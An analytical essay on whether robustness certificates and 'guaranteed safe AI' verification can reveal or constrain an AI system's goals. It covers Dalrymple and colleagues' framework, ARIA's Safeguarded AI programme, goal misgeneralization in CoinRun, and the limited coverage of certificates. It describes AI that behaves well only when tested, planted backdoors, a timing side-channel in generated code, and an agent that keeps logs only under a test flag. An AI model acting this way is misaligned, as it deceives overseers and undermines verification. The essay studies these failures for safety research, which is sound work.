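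But the requirement is about distances on a road, and the network receives only pixels. To prove that the car stops in time, someone has to describe mathematically how cars move and what a camera records when an obstacle is 35 metres away.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call such a description a world model. It represents how a system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. They call a system with all three components "guaranteed safe".

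In their formal definition, a policy π chooses an action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because people often cannot put exact odds on events. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates

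ψ(π, m),

and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a network controls the pump for a town's water tank, which holds 10 units. Each hour the network reads the level L and pumps in an amount a, and then the town uses an amount d. The world model is

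next level = L + a − d, where d is between 1 and 3.

The specification is that the tank never overflows or runs dry. To prove it, one can show that any level from 2 to 8 leads to another level from 2 to 8. The next level is at least L + a − 3 and at most L + a − 1, so it is enough that the network satisfies

5 − L ≤ a ≤ 9 − L for every L from 2 to 8.

This is a statement about the network's inputs and outputs, and the tools that produce robustness certificates can try to prove it. If they succeed and the level starts between 2 and 8, it stays in that range as long as the world model is accurate, whatever the town does within its limits.

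A proof that the same network is stable would be far weaker, because a network that let the town run out of water within eight hours by never pumping would still be stable against errors in the gauge reading.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. The top rank has no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A robustness certificate meets that description, but only because it concerns nothing outside the network. Its specification would rank lower, among those written by hand for limited properties. The highest-ranked specification would cover everything people might want in every context.

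The tank proof does not show what the network's goal is. A network that always pumps as little as the inequality allows will settle between levels 2 and 4, and one that always pumps as much as possible will stay between 6 and 8. The first may have learned to save electricity and the second to keep a reserve, but both have the same guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to limit the harm an AI system does whatever its goal, and their guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system.

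### Checking what the AI produces

In some of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give, the verifier doesn't need to examine a network. In one, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The verifier checks that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Finding a proof may be very hard, but they note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one.

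This approach gives some protection against an AI with a hidden goal. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about systems that behave well only when they recognise that someone is testing them. A proof about a finished program doesn't depend on how the AI behaved during tests. If the AI inserts a back door that the specification forbids, the proof fails.

The protection is limited to what the specification covers. Suppose the specification covers the program's answers but not how long the program takes to produce them. An AI could then write a password checker that provably gives the right answers but takes slightly longer for each correct letter, which lets an attacker guess the password one letter at a time.

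### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model, which the real world may not match. If a pipe bursts and the town's tank loses 6 units in an hour, the tank proof no longer applies, although it contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

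They suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the tank's model has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any hour. Over 1,000 hours, about six weeks, the guarantee is still 99.9%. If the chance is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 37%. The formula is correct, but someone has to justify the value of ε, the hourly chance of error, usually with evidence from observation. The result is then an estimate that depends partly on a proof.

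A verifier can also allow for ignorance by assuming a wider range of possible events. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the range. But widening the range makes the proof harder and eventually impossible. If the town's hourly use could vary by more than 10 units, no controller that has to choose before seeing the demand could keep a 10-unit tank safe. If other drivers might do anything, no car is provably safe on a public road.

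Even perfect laws of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues mention in a footnote that toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from data, and they recommend cautious statistical inference for this. Critics reply that gathering such data is often the hardest part of building a model, and that it may not be feasible for a human body or a society.

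How hard it is to get a wider guarantee depends on what someone wants to prove. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that would keep the risk of harmful uses of any DNA sequence below a set limit. That seems to require predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do in a human body. The paper also suggests a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more feasible because the machine only has to recognise sequences from a known list, but it offers no protection against pathogens that are not on the list.

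Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reason to state assumptions, but it gives us no reason to expect them to be true.

They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can plan reliably, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might choose. An AI might know enough to break into one power station without anybody having a model that covers every way of breaking into it.

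Supporters sometimes point to bridges. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with simplified models of steel and concrete. An AI could design bridges and provide a proof, which anyone could check, that each one follows the engineers' rules.

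But those rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a flaw that the rules do not forbid, so the designer's goal still matters wherever the rules are incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the general problem. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, so they want highly accurate specifications.

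### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2025 and 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple directed the programme at first. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", which blocks any action without a proof of safety.

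In late 2025 the programme stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI for the purpose, and the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for building models and proofs instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use the same AI without it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. Her May 2026 statement of its aims, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely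 international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

These changes also bear on the objection that AI would become good enough to help with verification only after the dangerous systems had arrived. AI already helps a great deal with writing proofs, earlier than the programme had planned for, but people still have to decide what to prove. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. Ammann also notes that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

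Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. It also funded a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains.

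If this work succeeds, it will make software safer, including software that AI writes. It will do much less to show that anyone can limit the harm done by a general-purpose AI agent, because a proof about a firewall covers only the firewall, and the AI that wrote it could have any goal.

### What a wider guarantee would need

Certificates can lead to the guarantees that supporters hope for only if someone writes a specification that captures the intended objective. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients could instead prove that a network reliably finds the patients whose care costs the most. A stronger proof would then increase the hospital's misplaced confidence that the network finds the sickest.

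Dalrymple and colleagues offer a possible definition of harm. Roughly, an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI recommends a drug that leaves a patient at 0.5 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, when another drug would have led to 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.4. The definition, which the paper presents only as a starting point, includes no rule for choosing the default.

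Learning the specification from people does not avoid the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data about human preferences fit several reward functions (formulas that score outcomes), even with unlimited data. They also consider requiring an AI never to give advice it believes is harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, so the guarantee would again depend on understanding the network's inner workings.

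Supporters also need a way to get from local proofs to wide ones. The tank proof covers every relevant input because the network reads a single number, so a verifier could divide the levels from 2 to 8 into 30 short intervals and check each one. Nobody can divide up all possible photographs or conversations this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving separate facts about a system's components and combining them, but some components have no formal specification to prove them against.

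ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, identifies another difficulty with checking a network piece by piece. No single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who checked each neuron separately would find nothing wrong even if the network as a whole were deceiving its users. The parts must be harmless individually and also unable to combine to produce a bad outcome, and proofs about each part alone do not establish the second condition.

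## The view that robustness is evidence of what a network has learned

Some researchers treat stability as a clue to how a network reaches its answers. If no small change to an image alters the network's answer, that answer cannot depend solely on a pattern that a small change could destroy. A certificate would then rule out some accounts of what the network has learned. This is the best reason to think that certificates might reveal something about a network's goals.

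### What a stable answer rules out

The inference is valid, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by computing the score

2s + wt

and answers "cat" when the score is positive. Here s measures the animal's shape and t measures a faint texture in the fur, and both run from −1 (like a dog) to 1 (like a cat). Small changes to the image can lower s by at most 0.1, but they can at the same time flip t from 1 to −1. For a clear photograph of a cat, with s = 1 and t = 1, the lowest score in the ball is 1.8 − w. A certificate for "cat" therefore proves that w, the weight on the texture, is less than 1.8.

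The certificate does not prove that w is zero. If w is 1.5, the network is certified on the clear photograph, but its score on a blurred one with s = 0.5 is 1 + 1.5t, so the answer depends on the texture. A certificate for a blurred photograph with t = 1 would lower the limit on w to 0.8. Certificates for ambiguous images are therefore better evidence of what a network relies on than certificates for easy ones, but they are harder to get.

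### Two experiments from 2019

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that ordinary networks rely heavily on faint patterns in their inputs. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it stays useful after the worst small change to the input.

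To isolate the features that are useful but not robust, they gave every training image a new label by a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "dog". They then altered each image very slightly so that an ordinary network also gave it the new label. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. In another version, they chose the new labels at random.

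| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned from the visible shapes under the fixed rule would label every cat in the test set a dog and do worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy must come from patterns that are too faint for people to see and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

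Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of dataset. They took a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images altered to mislead it. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until the network's internal response to the photograph matched its response to the training image. A new network trained on these altered photographs in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and resisted small changes to its input. When they altered the photographs using an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost no resistance to such changes.

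*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the debate that followed, reports that researchers who had doubted these results later reproduced and extended them. But Ilyas and colleagues note that instability can have causes other than faint useful patterns, since another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit them.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compares how ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, represent images. A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. The researchers took two photographs, say of a dog and a ship, and adjusted the pixels of the dog photograph until its representation matched that of the ship photograph.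 The altered photograph still looked like the dog when they used the ordinary network, but it looked like the ship when they used the adversarially trained one.

The method also worked when the search started from random noise, and for objects from classes absent from the training data. A close match in the robust network required much larger changes than those it had trained against. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that training for stability in small balls changes what a network responds to far outside them. If they are right, local robustness gives some evidence about a network's behaviour in general.

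### Robust networks and human perception

Both experiments are now history, and neither measured how closely robust networks match people. Later studies did, with mixed results.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images misled their best network and most of their human judges in the same way, which suggests that the network had picked up something people also see. They also fitted formulas that predict robustness from a network's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The formulas predict that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90% however much computing power goes into training. The team estimated that people would also get about 90% of the attacked images right. The match is suggestive, but the human figure assumes that people would correctly classify every image that the network did, and the attacks were designed to fool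 the network, not people.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated heavily altered images that a network still responds to in the same way. People recognised the images made for robust networks much better than those made for ordinary ones.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a newer explanation of why small changes fool networks. They argue that a network confidently assigns far too many images to each class, so every image lies close to one assigned to another class. They tested 18 networks by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network classified the image as, for example, a horse with more than 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise for an ordinary network, but for one of the most robust networks, which resisted attacks on 71% of test images, the results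 for a few classes were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer.

They also counted the directions in which the images assigned to one class varied. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, the count was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, 250 for the most robust ones and 10 for real photographs. By this measure, robust networks are closer to people but still far away. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is easy to fool, this happens while the image is still mostly the starting noise.

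Broader comparisons find a weaker link. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared the robustness of 118 vision networks to attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to brains or to human behaviour. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and average similarity to human behaviour about 7%. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness well, especially those that test how a network responds to texture or whether it relies on shape. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The networks agreed closely with one another but not with the monkeys, so robust training may lead networks to a common solution that brains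 do not use.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures generated to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time.

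The four networks had to average 50%, because whenever a person picks one of the two labels, one network is right and the other is wrong. That average is therefore weaker evidence against the networks than it looks. But one of them could have scored far above the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network that saw the pictures as people do would have reached about 86%, and none came close.

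Their other comparison does not have this problem. They tested 17 other robust networks, which had not been used to make the pictures, on the same pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the less robust. Because every network in the study was robust, the results cannot show whether robust training increased agreement with people. It may well have, since Reznik and colleagues mention earlier work on simpler images in which people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one.

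Robust training seems to make a network's perception more like ours in some respects, but large differences remain. Reznik and colleagues attribute these differences to the limited reach of the training, which constrains a network only near natural images, while their pictures did not have to be near any.

### From robust training to certificates

Most of this evidence comes from adversarially trained networks without certificates. Researchers measured these networks' robustness by attacking them, and a stronger attack might have produced lower figures. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. A network can be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

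The studies therefore show what a certain kind of training tends to produce, but we can't tell from a certificate how a network became stable. The constant classifier can be certified at every input without using any feature. A feature can also be robust and still wrong, like the number of bright pixels in a digit.

Two studies come closer because they use networks that can have certificates. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) applied randomized smoothing to a ResNet-50 and repeatedly changed an image in whatever direction most raised the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, this only adds grain. With the smoothed one, the image came to resemble the chosen class, though the result was often not very coherent, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. The reverse also seems to be true. *Do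 Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) trained networks so that such changes would look meaningful to people, and the networks became harder to fool.

But Kaur and colleagues changed their pictures by an ℓ2 distance of 40. At their noise level of σ = 0.5, a smoothed classifier whose top class wins with probability 0.999 in a two-class problem has a certified radius of 0.25 × 6.18, or about 1.5. The recognisable objects appeared at about 26 times that distance, where the certificate guarantees nothing.

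In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that each prediction comes with a certificate. They mapped which pixels most affected the network's answer and compared these maps with the parts of ImageNet photographs that people had marked as important. The maps matched people's choices better than maps from more than 100 other networks did. But they had also replaced the usual training objective with one that pushes the maps toward meaningful differences between classes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Lipschitz limit.

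One of their own examples shows that a readable map can be far from human understanding. A network that told cats from dogs with 96% accuracy seemed to rely mainly on eye colour and nose size. People can see both features, and the network is certifiable, but it did not need a full concept of a cat to tell the two animals apart.

### Features and goals

A certificate proving that a network perceives the world exactly as people do would still not show what goal the network has. A feature is something in the input that a network responds to, while a goal is what a system acts to bring about. The networks in these studies mostly assign labels to images and take no further action, so the experiments were not designed to detect a goal.

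Many of these papers use "alignment" to mean a match with human perception, which is easy to confuse with alignment to human values and intentions. Salvatore and colleagues distinguish the two. They describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem at the level of perception, and warn that getting AI to act on human values and intentions may be even harder.

Consider two agents in a video game that use the same network to recognise coins. One moves left when there is a coin on its left and right when there is a coin on its right. The other does the opposite. Call their choices f(x) and g(x). Since g only swaps the two moves,

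g(x′) = g(x) exactly when f(x′) = f(x).

Every certificate for the agent that seeks coins is therefore also a certificate for the agent that avoids them, with the same centre and radius. Images reconstructed from the two agents' representations would show the same coins. Anyone watching them play would notice the difference, but we cannot tell whether an agent seeks or avoids the coin just from knowing that it detects the coin rather than pixel noise.

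Evidence about perception can still help when two accounts of a goal require a system to perceive different things. Suppose a warehouse robot stops whenever a person is in view. Its makers hope it has learned to avoid people. But the cameras along the walkways, where people usually appeared during training, also brightened every pixel by 0.01, and the robot may have learned to stop for the brightening. If its decision to stop is certified at ℓ∞ radius 0.02 for an image with both a person and the brightening, the certified ball contains the same image without the brightening, so the robot would stop for that image too. If its decision to drive on is certified at the same radius for an image of an empty aisle without the brightening, then the brightening alone would not make it stop there. Enough certificates of both kinds would make it hard to believe that the robot had learned to stop for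 the brightening.

If everyone in the training images wore an orange vest, certificates would be much less useful for telling whether the network had learned to detect people or vests. Removing a vest changes many pixels by a large amount, so a small ball around an image of someone in a vest doesn't contain an image of the same person without it. Certificates also wouldn't help at all to determine whether the robot stops to protect people or to protect itself from a collision, because it has to detect the person either way.

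## Whether certified inputs reach the situations where a goal would show

A system with the wrong goal can behave well as long as that goal and the right one lead to the same actions. Certificates can help expose its goal only if they cover some inputs where the two goals lead to different actions. An experiment with a simple video game shows how far those inputs can be from the ones a system trained on.

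### An agent that ran past the coin

The game, CoinRun, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. Training took 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. They then tested the network on levels where the coin was in a random place within its reach. The network still dodged obstacles, but it generally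 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The coin often lies on the way right, so even a program that only moved or jumped to the right, choosing at random, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles could explain the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

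Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that cannot see the coin, so the rates from the two studies are not comparable. By their measure, the trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the baseline, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its skills in new conditions but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what its makers rewarded. Let R be the reward for getting the coin, R′ an imagined reward for reaching the right end, and π the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. If π_R and π_R′ are the best policies for the two rewards, Armstrong and colleagues' definition amounts to

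π ≈ π_R ≈ π_R′ on the training levels,

π ≈ π_R′, but not ≈ π_R, on the test levels.

An agent that got stuck in unfamiliar levels would not meet this definition. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes. It can also happen when the reward is exactly what the researchers intended, as it was in CoinRun.

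The same thing happened in their other games. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

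More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But someone has to realise in advance that the coin's position needs to vary.

### A certificate that fits both goals

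None of these researchers certified their agents. Suppose someone had taken an image from a training level and proved that changing its colour values by up to 0.05 each would not alter the agent's decision to go right. An agent whose goal is the coin would go right for all of these altered images, because the coin is on the right, and so would an agent whose goal is to reach the right end. The certificate could hold for either agent, and so could a certificate for every other image from the 100,000 training levels.

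An image of the level with the coin somewhere else lies outside the ball. Suppose the coin covers 20 pixels, each with three colour values, and that adding or removing it changes each value by 0.5. Moving the coin then changes 120 values, 60 at the old position and 60 at the new one. The new image is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, ten times the certified radius, and at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 × √120, or about 5.5.

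Someone could also certify an image with the coin on the agent's left. If the certified action were still "go right", that would be good evidence that the agent was not pursuing the coin. But running the agent once on that image would provide nearly all of this evidence. The certificate would add only a guarantee that faint noise does not change the action.

Langosco and colleagues also needed a new kind of level to find out whether their agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. Both goals lead to the same behavior on ordinary levels, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

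Its training method also used a second component, a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, and nothing in the training levels would have revealed this.

### How many balls it takes to cover the inputs

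If one ball does not reach the deciding levels, perhaps a very large number of balls would. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a box with sides of length 2r. If an input consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and 2r divides 1 exactly, covering every possible input takes

(1 / 2r)ⁿ

boxes. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. At a radius of 0.1, that makes 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. MNIST contains 70,000 images, and certificates for all of them would cover at most 7 parts in 10⁵⁴⁴ of the possible inputs. Doubling the radius to 0.2 barely helps, because it still takes 3⁷⁸⁴ boxes, about 10³⁷⁴.

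The number of boxes needed for complete coverage depends far more on the number of inputs than on the radius. A network that has only five inputs needs 50⁵ boxes, or about 300 million, at a radius of 0.01. Computers can check that many, so complete coverage is realistic for some small controllers.

A radius can also sound larger than it is because of the norm. For any change v to an input of n numbers,

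‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖v‖∞.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√n, because changing all n input numbers by the same amount ε produces an ℓ2 change of ε√n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 388. If all of them may change at once, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of only 1/388, or about 0.0026, in each. Image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover making the whole photograph one step brighter, although it does cover changing a single colour value from 0 to 1.

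Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate also loses coverage. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.1 for an MNIST digit covers some images at an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, which is the distance when all 784 pixels change by 0.1 (0.1 × √784). But it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, because changing a single pixel by more than 0.1 takes the image outside the certified region.

### Distances between real images

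Volume is arguably the wrong measure, because nearly all of those 10⁵⁴⁸ boxes contain only static, and a network in use will never receive inputs from most of them. A better test is whether the certified balls contain the images the network will receive.

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured are large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and stable, but they also imply that certificates have poor coverage. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a test image and a training image with a different label, next to the radius researchers commonly use.

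| Dataset | Common radius | Smallest distance | Distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 | 4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 45 |

At these radii, no ball around a training image contains a test image from another class. A ball might still contain test images from the same class, since Yang and colleagues compared only images with different labels.

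Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each MNIST test image to the closest other test image, whatever its label. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most images were much further from their closest neighbor. At a radius of 0.1, or even 0.3, no test image lies in the ball around another, so certificates for 9,999 of the 10,000 test images would not cover the last one.

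Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain that designers would like to know whether a network is robust in every relevant ball, but nobody has a formal description of which balls are relevant. Researchers therefore certify test images to estimate the network's robustness. The estimate is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't guarantee robustness in balls that nobody has checked.

If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images have certificates, then probably about 60% of further images from the same source would have them too. This inference is sound regardless of the number of boxes, but it doesn't extend to images from other sources. Langosco and colleagues' agent did well on levels with the coin at the right end, and a random sample of such levels, however large, would not have shown what it did when the coin was elsewhere.

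### Certificates for unfamiliar inputs

Another way around the coverage problem is to compute a new certificate for each input as it arrives, so that every input is the centre of its own ball. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) studied certificates used this way, when nobody knows the true label.

One study of traffic-sign networks found that certificates were a helpful filter on familiar inputs. In an example based on those networks, about 90% of the answers are right and 8% are wrong. If the user keeps only answers certified to at least a small radius, 80% of the images still get a right answer but only 2% get a wrong one. The filter removes three quarters of the mistakes and about a ninth of the correct answers. This is some evidence that wrong answers tend to have smaller certified radii.

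The filter is much less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Franco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a ReLU network has certificates at almost any input far enough from its training data. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and so does the certified radius.

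The A-or-B classifier has ℓ∞ certificates for every radius below 0.3 at (0.8, 0.2) and for every radius below 300 at (800, 200). Its largest certificates would be at points far from any training example.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that pixel values normally stay between 0 and 1, so an image can't get this far away. This makes their experiments more relevant to practice. They trained networks to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign, then computed certificates for traffic signs and for unrelated pictures, such as animals and house numbers. They measured how often a randomly chosen sign has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen unrelated picture. A score of 50% would mean that the radius doesn't help to tell the two apart.

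Certificates scored between 55% and 72% on three of the networks. The fourth network had also trained on unrelated photographs, to make it better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Certificates scored between 19% and 34% on it, so the unrelated test pictures usually had larger certified radii than the signs. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images scored above 97% on the same network. Certificates scored higher, 78% to 94%, in similar tests with handwritten digits. Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with a separate detector.

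Restricting the coin-collecting agent to certified decisions would not solve the problem. If its decision to run past the coin is stable under small changes to the image, that decision will be certified too. A detector of unfamiliar images might not help much either, because a level with a moved coin contains only things the agent has seen before.

### Different behaviour with the same certificates

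The coin experiment suggests that certificates on familiar inputs leave an agent's behaviour elsewhere open. A simple construction proves it. Take the classifier that answers A when x1 − x2 is positive, with its certificate of ℓ∞ radius 0.1 at (0.8, 0.2). Inside the ball, x1 is never more than 0.9. Now change the score to

x1 − x2 − 100 × ReLU(x1 − 0.95).

The new unit outputs 0 everywhere in the ball, so every score there is unchanged and the certificate still holds. At (1, 0.2), the unit lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.8 − 5 = −4.2, which changes the answer from A to B.

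This works for any finite number of certificates and any input z outside all the certified balls. Let d be the distance from z to the nearest ball, and add the function

h(x) = ReLU(d − |x1 − z1| − … − |xn − zn|),

which a network can compute because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The sum of the changes to all coordinates is never smaller than the distance in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. For any x in a certified ball, that sum is therefore at least d, and h(x) is 0. At z itself, h equals d. Adding a large enough multiple of h to the score of any chosen class makes the network output that class at z, while all its certificates remain true.

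An engineer could do the same to an agent that always goes right, by adding a part that detects a coin on the left and makes the agent go left. The training levels never have a coin on the left, so if this part ignores anything fainter than the certified radius, it stays inactive in every ball around a training image. The new agent would turn back for coins that the old one runs past, but it would keep all the old agent's certificates from the training levels.

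The addition would change the results of some certification methods. The steep slope in the first example greatly raises the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so a method that relies on that constant would calculate much smaller radii, even though the true ones had not changed. Limiting the constant also rules out such sudden changes in the scores. But the scores can still change gradually over the distance between two balls, and for MNIST that distance is usually much larger than the balls.

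The construction shows that such a network is possible, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one. People can, however, produce one on purpose. Cullen and colleagues list backdoor attacks, which plant harmful behaviour in a network during training, among the threats that certificates against altered inputs do not address. And Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to run past coins without anyone planting that behaviour.

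### When the deciding input lies inside the ball

A certificate can distinguish between two goals if they call for different outputs for some input in its ball. This was true of the warehouse robot that might have learned to stop when the image brightened faintly. It can also be true for text, because changing a single character can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

Suppose an AI agent's instructions contain the line "test=1" during trials and "test=0" in real use. Its makers hope it has learned to always keep a record of its actions, but it may have learned to do so only during trials. If someone proves that changing any single character of the instructions would not alter its decision to keep the record, then the agent does not rely on that line alone, at least in that situation. If the proof fails because the agent deletes the record at "test=0", the makers have learned something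 even more important, which is that its record-keeping there depends on that line.

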